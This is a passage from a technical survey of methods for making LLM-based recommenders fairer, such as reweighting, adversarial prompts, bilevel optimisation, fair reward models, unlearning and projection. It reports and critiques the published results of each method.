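Reweighting changes the prediction loss itself. Each example's loss is multiplied by a weight, usually the group's desired share of the data divided by its actual share. Take 1,000 examples, 800 from men and 200 from women, that should count equally:

$$w_{\text{men}} = \frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625 \qquad w_{\text{women}} = \frac{0.50}{0.20} = 2.5$$

The men's examples now count as 800 × 0.625 = 500 and the women's as 200 × 2.5 = 500. The weighting also adds noise, because the model relies heavily on a few examples. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 640 by a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

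In the computing example, a model that couldn't distinguish men from women would recommend the course to 55% of all users before reweighting and 48% afterwards. A model that could distinguish them would still recommend it to 60% of men and 36% of women after reweighting. The weights change how much an error on a woman's example counts, but not which answer is correct for her. Reweighting can therefore stop the majority's tastes from dominating, but it can't remove a stereotype in users' own choices.

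Jiang and colleagues adapted reweighting to language-model recommenders to balance groups of items, not groups of users. They split each user's record into a history and a target, the item the model has to predict. The weight of group $G$ is

$$W_G = \frac{\text{share of } G \text{ in the histories}}{\text{share of } G \text{ among the targets}}$$

A genre that makes up 50% of the histories but 80% of the targets gets a weight of 0.625. A film that belongs to several genres gets the average of their weights. The developer computes the weights once before training, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

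They fine-tuned LLaMA on 65,536 examples from each of two data sets, MovieLens 1M for films and Steam for video games. The baseline, BIGRec, has the model write one title and then ranks all real items by how close their vectors are to it. The researchers grouped items by genre and, separately, into five equally large classes by popularity. They measured unfairness as the average difference between a group's share of the recommendations and its share of users' histories. In percentage points, before and after reweighting, the results were:

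| Groups | Data | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | MovieLens | 10.44 → 9.90 | 2.85 → 1.98 | 1.28 → 1.60 |
| Popularity | Steam | 4.11 → 3.71 | 5.90 → 6.91 | 9.00 → 9.59 |
| Genre | MovieLens | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| Genre | Steam | 1.58 → 1.38 | 1.06 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.78 |

Reweighting made the first recommendation fairer in every case. It also made lists of every length fairer by genre, but it made three of the four longer lists less fair by popularity. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the matching step, which the weights don't affect. The model generates only one title, and the rest of the list consists of that title's neighbours, many of them obscure. On Steam, the longer lists already contained too few popular games, so pushing the model away from popular titles probably made the imbalance worse. Accuracy hardly changed, with the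 hit rate for the top five staying between 3.4% and 3.5%.

None of this shows whether women and men get equally good recommendations. A later paper, *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu, 2026), did balance demographic groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MovieLens 1M, where 3,620 of the 4,995 users they kept were men. They drew more examples from some users than from others, which has a similar effect to weighting examples. The original training set had 20 examples from every user. The gender-balanced set was the same size, but had an average of 13.8 examples from each man and 36.3 from each woman.

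Balancing by gender reduced the top-ten hit rate from 12.47% to 11.32% and widened the gap between men and women from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. The extra examples came from the same women's histories, so they probably repeated much of what the model had already seen. The widening is weak evidence of a real effect, because with 1,375 women and one hidden film per user, the gap has a standard error of about one percentage point. Neither gap is clearly different from zero, so there may have been no gap to close.

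Balancing by age, with a split at 35, gave better results, improving some of the fairness measures and largely preserving the hit rate. However, under-35s already made up 57% of the original data, so this balancing changed the data much less. Goksu and colleagues also trained each version only once, and their results were sensitive to minor choices. In another experiment, writing titles as "Matrix, The" instead of "The Matrix" raised the hit rate from 10.67% to 12.47%, a bigger change than either kind of balancing was likely to produce. A developer comparing a fair model with an ordinary one should therefore format titles the same way for both.

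### Training against a classifier

A model can treat women differently without being told their gender, because it can infer gender from what someone has watched. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a recommender based on T5, an older Google language model. The prompts identified users and films by number and contained no personal details. Asking the model about a user's attributes didn't work, but a classifier trained on the vectors the model computed for each user predicted gender with an AUC of 74.7% on MovieLens. AUC is roughly the chance that the classifier ranks a random woman and a random man in the right order, so guessing would score 50%.

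Their remedy, the counterfactually fair prompt, targets users' demographic attributes. It consists of a short series of trained vectors, not words, placed in front of the request, and the recommender's own parameters stay frozen. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the classifier learns to recover the attribute from the user's vectors. In the other, the prompt learns to make the classifier fail while keeping the recommendations accurate:

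$$L_{\text{prompt}} = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The minus sign means that the prompt's loss falls when the classifier's rises. The steps have to alternate because the prompt could otherwise lower its loss just by making women's vectors look like men's and the reverse. The current classifier would then be wrong every time, but it could recover in the next round by swapping its answers. Removing the gender information gives the prompt a lower loss in the long run.

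In the test, the model had to find the film a user had really watched among 100 random others. It did this once with only the user's number and once with the viewing history as well. On MovieLens, adding the prompt changed the results as follows:

| Attribute removed | Classifier's AUC | First-place hit rate, no history | First-place hit rate, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.7% → 54.2% | 20.6% → 16.4% | 30.3% → 26.8% |
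| Age | 67.4% → 52.9% | 20.6% → 21.2% | 30.3% → 31.2% |
| Occupation | 56.5% → 50.0% | 20.6% → 21.0% | 30.3% → 31.7% |

Removing age and occupation did not reduce accuracy, but removing gender reduced first-place hits by a fifth when the model had no history to use. The top-ten hit rate fell much less, from 67.3% to 65.8%. Hua and colleagues compared the method with four older fair recommenders. With histories, the best of these had a first-place hit rate of 23.5% for gender, compared with 26.8% for UP5, and left the classifier with an AUC of 58.3%. Without histories, one older method was slightly more accurate than UP5 for gender, at 16.7%, but the classifier's AUC was also higher.

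The second data set, on insurance purchases, provides limited evidence because the classifier could barely guess age or gender even before treatment. For age and occupation, the published results without histories are identical with and without the prompt. The classifier could detect marital status before treatment, and the method reduced its AUC from 69.3% to 52.2%, while the first-place hit rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

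Users may want the model to ignore several attributes at once, but training a prompt for each combination soon becomes impractical, since three attributes can be combined in seven ways and ten in 1,023. Hua and colleagues instead trained one prompt per attribute and a small extra layer that merges the prompts for whichever attributes the user chooses. With gender, age and occupation all removed, the first-place hit rate without histories was 20.2%, higher than with gender alone removed. Removing more information shouldn't restore accuracy, so the difference probably comes from the extra layer or from variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues note in their survey that many fairness studies report only a single run, which makes such differences hard to interpret.

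A larger $\lambda$ made the model fairer but less accurate, as in the computing example. The result also depended on the classifier. When the researchers trained the prompt against a weaker probe, that probe did no better than chance, but the original classifier could still recover marital status. A low AUC therefore shows only that one classifier failed, so an auditor should try to recover the attribute with a stronger classifier that was not used in training.

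Hiding an attribute also doesn't guarantee fair lists. The classifier was given only the vectors for the user's number. When the prompt includes a viewing history, the model also computes vectors for those films, and these may still reveal gender. The published tests measured the classifier's success and the hit rate, but didn't compare the lists that men and women received. A counterfactual test or a count of recommendations by group could show differences between the lists, which the AUC doesn't measure. The evidence covers only gender, age, occupation and marital status. Hua and colleagues knew of no suitable data set for studying historically disadvantaged groups.

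More recent methods try to remove attributes without training two models against each other. Ma and colleagues describe one that uses a projection (a calculation that removes the part of a representation associated with the attribute) and small gated adapters to preserve accuracy. *FAIDER* steers the choice of items as the model writes the list and does not change the representation.

### Adjusting item vectors and the recommender in turn

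Some systems use a language model only to turn text about each item, such as a book's title, into a vector. A smaller conventional recommender then learns from these vectors which items to suggest to each user. Such a system can be unfair because the vectors represent some items poorly or because popular items dominate the training data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BiFair*, try to correct both with two-level optimisation. Let $Z$ stand for the item vectors and $\theta$ for the parameters of the projector, the small trained component that adapts them for recommendation. The method solves

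$$\min_Z L(\theta^*(Z), Z) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(Z) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, Z)$$

BiFair looks for item vectors that give the lowest loss once the projector has adjusted to them. Fully retraining the projector after every small change to the vectors would take far too long, so BiFair takes one training step for the projector with the vectors fixed, estimates how the vectors should change given that step, updates them and repeats. The language model stays frozen throughout.

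Both levels of this design minimise the same loss, which already includes fairness, and training alternates between which parameters it updates. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the design as separating usefulness from fairness.

That loss has no fixed weights for the groups. At each training step, the method computes a loss for every group of items and converts these losses into shares that add up to one. It then looks for an update that makes the shares more equal, as measured by their entropy, without raising any group's loss. If one genre has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27 and the entropy is 0.58. Equal losses would give the maximum entropy, 0.69. Because no group's loss may rise, the method cannot equalize the shares by making recommendations worse for the group that is doing well.

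BiFair targets item groups, defined by popularity or genre. The researchers tested it on Amazon reviews of films, games and books, with the most popular 10% of items as one group and the rest as another, and separately with genres as groups. Their main measure was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of recommendation quality across groups divided by its mean, so lower is fairer. The comparison included five other fairness methods, among them reweighting and ITFR, which gives extra attention to disadvantaged groups:

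| Groups | Data | No fairness method | Reweighting | ITFR | BiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Films | 0.365 | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.286 |
| Popularity | Games | 0.439 | 0.410 | 0.373 | 0.345 |
| Popularity | Books | 0.436 | 0.606 | 0.410 | 0.356 |
| Genre | Films | 0.914 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.844 |
| Genre | Games | 0.390 | 0.464 | 0.361 | 0.302 |
| Genre | Books | 0.809 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.712 |

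BiFair performed best in all six comparisons, while reweighting made the gap larger in two of them. BiFair had little effect on accuracy. Recall, the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points and rose slightly for games grouped by genre.

The size of the gain depended on the language model that supplied the vectors. For games grouped by popularity, BiFair reduced the variation by 21% with SFR-Embedding-Mistral (the model used in the main tests), 14% with Llama 2 and only 3% with Qwen2.5. Large differences also remained with BiFair. Recall for the worst-served quarter of film genres was still under a fifth of the overall figure.

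A developer could define the groups by country instead of genre, so that the loss favours equally good recommendations for universities in each country. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Training this way would require data on which universities students chose, and those choices may reflect unequal access to money and visas. Equal quality also doesn't guarantee exposure in proportion to a reference share. A recommender could identify the few students who chose a Ghanaian university as reliably as those who chose an American one and still recommend Ghana very rarely.

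### Several attributes at once

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to users' demographic attributes in *Improving Multi-attribute Fairness in LLM-Based Recommenders*. Their method creates pairs of examples that differ in a sensitive attribute and trains the model to give both examples similar hidden states, the vectors it computes while reading a prompt. The method needs no human judgements of which answers are fair.

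Bringing the pairs together isn't enough by itself, since a model could do that perfectly by giving every request the same hidden state. Contrastive losses usually prevent this by also pushing unrelated requests apart. If $h$ is the hidden state for a request, $h'$ that for its altered twin and $h_j$ those for other requests, a common form is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(h, h')/\tau}}{e^{s(h, h')/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(h, h_j)/\tau}}$$

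where $s$ measures similarity and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is low when a woman interested in engineering gets nearly the same hidden state as a man with the same interest, but a different one from a woman interested in history.

Attributes can interfere with one another if a single adapter has to deal with them all. Fan and colleagues therefore use a mixture of experts, in which several LoRA adapters share the work. In a typical design of this kind, a small gate looks at the input and decides how much each adapter contributes:

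$$\text{output} = W x + \sum_k g_k(x)\, B_k A_k x$$

Here $W$ is the frozen matrix, $B_k A_k$ is the pair of thin matrices in adapter $k$, and $g_k(x)$ is the share the gate assigns to that adapter. One adapter might come to handle gender and another age, with both contributing when a prompt mentions a 60-year-old woman. The method also orders the training examples from easy to hard according to the attributes involved, presumably so that the model learns changes to one attribute before changes to several.

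Fan and colleagues report that the method worked on two public data sets. It suits cases such as the university audit, which combined gender, economic class and nationality. But it aims for identical treatment, so it is a poor fit for attributes such as nationality, which affects fees and visas. The altered twins also have to be realistic. If a program changes "woman" to "man" but leaves in a women's college, the model learns from a profile that almost no real person would have.

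*Investigating and Mitigating Stereotype-aware Unfairness in LLM-based Recommendations* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses experts similarly, but assigns them to stereotypes that link groups of users with groups of items. This suits cases such as the association of women with nursing better than treating users and items separately. Ma and colleagues therefore class the work as two-sided.

### What a loss cannot supply

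All these methods change how likely a model is to recommend options it has already learned about, but none of them supplies facts about new ones. A fairness term can move up a Ghanaian university that the model ranks far below Oxford, but only if the university appeared in its training text. A term that rewarded any plausible name containing "Ghana" might even train the model to invent universities.

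We can check this argument against some of the experiments. Jiang and colleagues removed five film genres from the fine-tuning data and found that the model still occasionally recommended films from them, such as the 1992 comedy *The Mighty Ducks*. The fine-tuning data contained no comedies, so the model must have learned about the film in pretraining. A fairness term may therefore be able to get a model to recommend options that are missing from the fine-tuning data or from its usual lists. This matters for the university audit, which recorded what the models suggested but not what they could have said about the universities they left out.

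A developer can prevent invented names by restricting the model to a catalogue. In Goksu and colleagues' first version, 2.08% of the recommended films weren't in the catalogue. Blocking every token that didn't continue a catalogue title reduced this to zero, but the hit rate hardly changed, from 7.47% to 7.43%. The restriction guarantees that the recommended options exist, but it doesn't help the model match them to users.

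Goksu and colleagues added 7,683 questions and answers about film genres and plots to the fine-tuning data. The hit-rate gap narrowed for both gender and age, without much loss in the hit rate itself. The gender gap had been too small to measure reliably even before this, so the result is only weak evidence of greater fairness. The training objective contained no fairness term, so the new information came from the added examples.

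However, changing the loss can have some of the same effect as adding data. If a university appears in only a few training examples, giving them more weight can help the model learn the facts they contain, but reweighting adds no information about a university that appears in none.

BiFair comes closest to an exception, because it changes the item vectors. If the language model has represented a book poorly, the behaviour of the book's readers can improve its vector. This only works for books that have readers, and Zhang and colleagues excluded items that didn't appear in the training data from their tests. Their results also suggest that better information about items can matter more than the fairness loss. For books grouped by popularity, the most even traditional recommender, which didn't use text, had a coefficient of variation of 0.658. A recommender with language-model vectors and no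 fairness method reached 0.436, and BiFair lowered this to 0.356. The systems differed in other ways too, so the text may not account for all of the drop from 0.658 to 0.436.

Before fine-tuning a model that recommends universities, a developer can test whether it has accurate information about the ones it leaves out. They can pick 50 universities that never appear in the model's lists, ask it where each one is, what it teaches and whom it admits, and check the answers against the universities' websites. If the answers are right, training with a fairness term could lead the model to recommend these universities more often. If they are wrong or invented, the developer first needs to add the facts to the training data or the prompt.

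## Correcting a model after fine-tuning

Methods that change the fine-tuning loss require retraining the model for every new fairness target. In *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 35 hours to fine-tune and test one film recommender with 8 billion parameters. Other methods correct the finished model, though most still need access to its parameters.

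### How much bias comes from pretraining

A developer who only balances the fine-tuning data may miss bias that the model had already. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UFO*, tried to separate the two sources for groups of items. For each group $G$, such as a film genre, $R(G)$ is its share of the recommendations divided by its share of users' histories. They treat $\log R(G)$ as the sum of a bias from pretraining, $b_{\text{pre}}(G)$, and a shift from fine-tuning, $b_{\text{ft}}(G)$, plus a constant that is the same for every genre. The spread across genres is then

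$$\text{Var}(\log R) = \text{Var}(b_{\text{pre}}) + \text{Var}(b_{\text{ft}}) + 2\,\text{Cov}(b_{\text{pre}}, b_{\text{ft}})$$

Suppose pretraining gives comedies a bias of 0.2 and documentaries a bias of −0.2. Compared with users' histories, the model favours comedies over documentaries by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or 1.5. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to comedies and takes 0.1 from documentaries, the factor rises to 1.8. The covariance is positive here because fine-tuning moves each genre's bias further from zero.

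The researchers measured this for ten MovieLens genres with Llama-2-7B. They defined each film's bias as the correction to its score that most improved predictions on held-out data, then averaged the biases within each genre. Measurements before and after fine-tuning gave a covariance of 0.000773. In seven of the ten genres, fine-tuning shifted the bias in the same direction as pretraining had.

The conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies inherited bias rests on thin evidence. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads 17% of the time, and the covariance is hard to interpret without the two variances. Before fine-tuning, the model also often gave long, irrelevant answers, which made its bias hard to estimate. Still, the formula shows why the final model is the right one to measure. Fine-tuning adds its own variance, so it can widen the spread even when the covariance is slightly negative.

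### Self-play against the model's own recommendations

UFO corrects the fine-tuned model in rounds. In each round, the current model, called the corrector, recommends the next item for each user history in a sample. A new copy of the model, called the judge, learns to distinguish these recommendations from the items users chose. The judge then becomes the corrector for the next round.

One set of parameters can do both jobs because the judge's score for an item depends on how much more probable the item is under the new copy than under a reference model. Raising the scores of real choices therefore also makes the copy more likely to recommend them. For a history $s$, a real next item $i$ and a recommended item $i'$, the loss is

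$$L = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(i \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(i' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i' \mid s)}\right]\right)\right)$$

If the corrector recommends too many comedies, comedies appear more often among the $i'$ than among the $i$, and training makes the corrector less likely to recommend them. Once the two sets have the same distribution, there is no difference between them for the judge to learn. The model also writes a marker for the item's group before the title, which makes its preferences between groups explicit.

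Many rounds of this could damage accuracy, so the reference model mixes the current model with the original fine-tuned one:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(i \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{current}}(i \mid s)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{original}}(i \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.4$ and three to five rounds. Without the mixing, the top-five hit rate on MovieLens was 3.61% instead of 3.73%, and recommendations were slightly less fair by popularity.

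Zhang and colleagues compared UFO with reweighting and with SPPO, an earlier method that also uses the model's own recommendations as negative examples. The genre gap below is the average difference between a genre's share of first recommendations and its share of histories, in percentage points:

| Data | Measure | Untreated | Reweighting | SPPO | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Genre gap | 3.59 | 3.35 | 2.98 | 2.75 |
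| MovieLens | Top-five hit rate | 3.10% | 2.98% | 3.57% | 3.73% |
| Steam games | Genre gap | 2.83 | 2.68 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Steam games | Top-five hit rate | 9.26% | 8.89% | 10.43% | 10.77% |
| Amazon music | Genre gap | 3.96 | 3.05 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| Amazon music | Top-five hit rate | 2.42% | 2.37% | 2.74% | 2.94% |

UFO did best throughout, but SPPO alone achieved 71–85% of UFO's reduction in the genre gap. Large differences remained. For example, the most over-recommended and most under-recommended genres on Amazon music were still 33 percentage points apart.

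In these tests, the researchers grouped only items, by genre, popularity or title length, and didn't consider users' gender or nationality. UFO also has no fairness term. Its target is users' recorded next choices, which the researchers regard as a reasonable balance of fairness and accuracy. That may be acceptable for films, but UFO, like reweighting, can't remove a stereotype in users' own choices.

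The researchers also tried a target based on the items in users' histories. This reduced the popularity gap on MovieLens from 5.96 to 5.58 points, but the hit rate fell from 3.73% to 2.38%.

### Putting fairness into the reward model

Preference training makes it possible to aim for something other than users' past choices. A developer first trains a reward model, which scores answers, on pairs where a person preferred one answer to the other. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to write answers with high scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model's probability of agreeing with the person is

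$$p = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Ordinary training makes $p$ as high as possible across all pairs. If most of the raters are from one group, or share a prejudice, the reward model learns that too.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add constraints to this step. Their method, FARO, comes in three versions:

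| Constraint | What must be nearly equal for all groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of $p$ |
| Equalised odds | The average of $p$ among pairs the reward model ranks correctly, and among those it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average of $p$ among cases that share a permitted attribute, such as age or education |

The last version compares different cases within the same age or education group. Despite its name, it is not a counterfactual test, because it never changes the gender in a request.

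FARO adds the constraints to training as penalties and adjusts their weights automatically. A weight rises when the gap between groups exceeds the limit and falls when the gap is below the limit, so the developer sets a tolerable gap instead of guessing the weight. To limit the number of constraints, FARO compares every group with one reference group. With nine groups, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 36. If each group is within 0.02 of the reference, no two groups can differ by more than 0.04.

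### Whether a fair reward gives a fair model

Fine-tuning maximises the reward while keeping the language model close to its starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The second term measures how far the model has moved, and a small $\beta$ lets it move further. Choi and colleagues give a theorem about what happens to fairness in this step. With $\Delta$ for the gap between groups, they state that

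$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{fair reward}}) \leq \Delta(\pi_{\text{ordinary reward}}) + \varepsilon$$

The small term $\varepsilon$ reflects imperfect optimisation and shrinks with more training. A separate sampling error depends on the size of the smallest group, and halving this error takes about four times as many examples from that group.

The constraint offers a weaker guarantee for recommendations than it appears to, because it equalises how well the reward model matches raters' preferences, not what the language model recommends. Suppose male raters prefer answers that suggest engineering and female raters prefer answers that suggest nursing. An ordinary reward model matches the men's preferences with probability 0.8 and the women's with probability 0.6. Training for parity could raise the women's figure to 0.8, which would make the reward fairer by the constraint's measure but strengthen the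 stereotype in the recommendations. If the language model starts out equally likely to suggest either career and $\beta$ is 1, it would then recommend engineering to 80% of men and 20% of women, compared with 80% and 40% under the ordinary reward.

The proof also relies on the claim that a smaller gap in the reward always leads to a smaller gap in the model, which isn't true in general. Suppose the reward model agrees with men with probability 0.7 on every pair, and with women with probability 0.5 on half the pairs and 0.9 on the rest. Both averages are 0.7, so the reward has no gap. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that starts undecided between the two answers learns to give men the preferred one almost every time and women only 75% of the time. If the reward model instead agreed with women with probability 0.9 on every pair, the reward gap would be 0.2, but the trained model would have almost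 no gap.

The experiments used PRISM, a collection of preferences that records raters' demographic details. The researchers tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to answer with a stereotype. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. On these, the bias scores were as follows, where zero means no bias:

| Model | Original | Parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual |
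|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy never dropped by more than 1.9 percentage points. However, the baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on the same preferences without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preferences themselves. The reward model chose the answers directly, so the scores don't measure whether fairness persists after fine-tuning.

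A second test used the reward model to pick the best of ten generated answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. Toxicity fell by 54–81% for Gemma but by less than 10% for the other two models. None of the tests involved recommendations.

A reward model can also score the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model on 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human judgements 75% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time.

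The language model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each decision, and chains whose steps score higher get more weight in the vote. At the main setting, a chain with an average score of 0.93 has about three times the weight of one with 0.70. This method narrowed the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants by 25–75% on a data set about reoffending, without reducing accuracy. It also reduced gender gaps in guessing people's occupations from their biographies by more than 20%.

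The scores can't always distinguish mentioning a group from stereotyping it. In one example, a chain that mentioned the defendant's race without using it in the decision scored 0.744, and one that did use it scored 0.745. The method might also penalise a model acting as a university adviser for mentioning nationality when discussing visas, even though it has good reason to.

### Unlearning selected training examples

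A developer can try to undo the effect of the examples that caused the bias instead of adding a new objective. Li and colleagues' method, FUDLR, first chooses those examples and then estimates what the model would have been without them.

The choice uses influence functions, a way of predicting how a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more. Let $B(\theta)$ be a bias measure, such as the demographic parity gap between men and women. The influence of example $z$ on it is

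$$I(z) = -\nabla B(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z; \theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z; \theta)$ is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. If $I(z)$ is positive, giving the example more weight would increase the bias, so removing it should reduce the bias.

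FUDLR then learns a mask, a number $m(z)$ between 0 and 1 for each of $N$ candidate examples, by minimising

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_z m(z) \left[-\lambda_{\text{fair}}\, I(z) + \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, L(z; \theta) + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\right]$$

The first term favours removing examples that increase bias, the second protects accuracy, and the last keeps the number of removals small. Each example has its own term, and everything else in the brackets stays fixed while the method learns the mask. The best mask therefore removes an example when $\lambda_{\text{fair}} I(z)$ is greater than the sum of the other two terms. The accuracy term protects examples with a high loss, which the model predicts badly, but these may not be the ones it learns most from.

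The second stage changes the parameters in a single step:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \text{ removed}} H^{-1} \nabla L(z; \theta)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. This approximates where training would have ended without the removed examples. Computing it for a whole language model would be very expensive, so FUDLR considers only a random tenth of the training examples for removal and updates only the last layer of LoRA adapters.

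Correcting and testing the model took about 1.5 hours, compared with 35 hours for training and testing the base model. FUDLR starts from that trained base model, so it only avoids the time needed to retrain it.

The gains in fairness were mostly small. On MovieLens, Li and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias both with and without the user's gender in the prompt:

| Measure | Gender not in prompt | Gender in prompt |
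|---|---|---|
| Top-5 hit rate | 2.20% → 2.26% | 1.98% → 2.04% |
| Top-20 hit rate | 3.36% → 3.40% | 3.32% → 3.42% |
| Hit-rate gap, top 5 (points) | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.33 → 0.01 |
| Hit-rate gap, top 20 (points) | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.50 |
| Demographic parity gap, top 5 | 0.1551 → 0.1550 | 0.1554 → 0.1468 |
| Demographic parity gap, top 20 | 0.0974 → 0.0961 | 0.0942 → 0.0918 |

Including gender in the prompt made the top-20 hit-rate gap seven times larger, though the gap was tiny to begin with. The paper marks the other changes as statistically significant, but the test set had only 5,000 cases. A rise from 2.20% to 2.26% is three extra hits, too few to establish a difference on one run. If women made up a little over a quarter of the test cases, as they do among MovieLens users, each hit-rate gap would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. So neither the narrowing to 0.01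 nor the widening to 0.50 is good evidence of a real change.

In a separate test on popularity, the other terms in the mask removed almost all of the fairness term's effect. With the fairness term alone, the share of less popular films in the top five rose from 32.6% in the untreated model to 37.0%, but the hit rate fell from 2.20% to 1.84%. With all three terms, the hit rate recovered, but the share of less popular films was only 32.8%.

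Li and colleagues also compared the one-step update with a model retrained without the chosen examples, using a version of FUDLR that targets popularity and gender bias together. The two models' top-five hit rates differed by 0.28 percentage points, whereas FUDLR had improved on the untreated model by only 0.10 points. Their demographic parity gaps for the top 20 differed by 0.018, whereas FUDLR had reduced the gap by 0.015. The approximation error is therefore as large as the effects the method is supposed to produce.

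FUDLR can also only remove examples from the fine-tuning data. It can't remove an association that the model learned from web text during pretraining, but the parameter update might happen to offset it.

### Removing the direction that encodes an attribute

Projection removes the directions in a model's vectors that reveal the user's gender or age, and it needs no gradient training of the language model. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict gender from a prompt's vector $h$. If the classifier's weights are $w$, the corrected vector is

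$$h^* = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

This sets the component of $h$ along $w$ to zero, so that classifier can no longer predict gender from $h$. Another classifier may still predict gender from a different direction, so the developer repeats the process until new classifiers fail.

Projecting out the gender direction also removes part of any other trait whose direction overlaps with it. If the direction for liking romance films has a cosine of 0.6 with the gender direction, projection removes 36% of the variation along the romance direction. The model then becomes worse at telling which users like romance films, even when comparing one woman with another.

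Cui, Wang and Ning use this approach with two additions in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*. A linear classifier can miss gender information that depends on combinations of components, so they first extend the vector with 4,096 random cosine functions of it, which lets the classifier detect nonlinear patterns too.

The rest of the language model takes a vector of the original length, so the method keeps only the part of the projection that acts on the original components. This weakens the guarantee. For example, if a classifier puts half of its squared weight on the added functions, the shortened projection removes only half of the component it was meant to remove. The method therefore checks for leaks after every round of training and recomputes the projection if necessary.

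The second addition is a pair of gates for handling several attributes. For $K$ attributes with projections $P_1, \dots, P_K$, the first gate computes

$$h^* = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k (P_k h - h)$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ depend on the prompt and add up to one. A second gate controls a small LoRA adapter for each attribute, and each adapter learns to restore information that helps with recommendations.

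The researchers tested this with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, which had to pick the film a user really watched from 100 candidates. Leakage is how far a classifier's AUC is from the 50% of random guessing, in percentage points:

| Attribute removed | Leakage | First-place hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.0% |
| Gender | 21.9 → 0.9 | 39.7% |
| Age | 19.1 → 0.6 | 38.2% |
| Occupation | 12.4 → 1.7 | 38.6% |
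| All three | 17.8 → 0.2 (average) | 56.1% |

Removing one attribute reduced the model's correct first choices by about a third. The resulting hit rates are still higher than those of UP5, the trained prompt that hides attributes from a classifier, but UP5 used a different and less accurate base model. Removing gender reduced UP5's correct first choices by about 12%, compared with 32% here.

Removing three attributes hurt performance far less than removing one, probably because the gates and adapters are designed for several attributes. But the low leakage is puzzling. Because the weights add up to one, the first gate can't fully remove three separate directions at once. It removes a third of each on average, and a classifier can still detect a direction that has only shrunk. The adapters train only on prediction loss, which doesn't penalize them for reintroducing gender information. The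 paper doesn't test the adapters without the projection, which would help to explain the low leakage.

Activation steering is a gentler version of the same idea. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) finds the direction by comparing the model's internal activity on two inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute. It then shifts the activity along that direction by an amount the developer chooses after measuring bias and accuracy at several strengths. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) used steering to reduce gender gaps in identifying people's professions from biographies, but that task has one right answer per biography and doesn't involve producing a list of recommendations.

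In *Fair on the Surface?*, removing the gender direction made the recommendations for men and women more different. The researchers removed it from the five layers where it was clearest, testing Qwen2.5-7B on books and films and Qwen3-32B on films. They suggest that the removal destabilised how the model generates recommendations. The prompt also still contained the word "woman" or "man", which the unedited layers could use. A developer who tries projection should therefore compare the actual recommendations before and after.

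## Telling the model to be fair

Someone who can edit only the prompt can still add a fairness instruction, a sentence that tells the model to avoid bias. This requires no training data or access to the parameters, and it makes the prompt a few dozen words longer. It takes less effort than any other remedy, so it makes a good baseline. A projection or a fairness-aware loss isn't worth the extra effort if it does no better than the added sentence.

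### Three wordings for jobs and news

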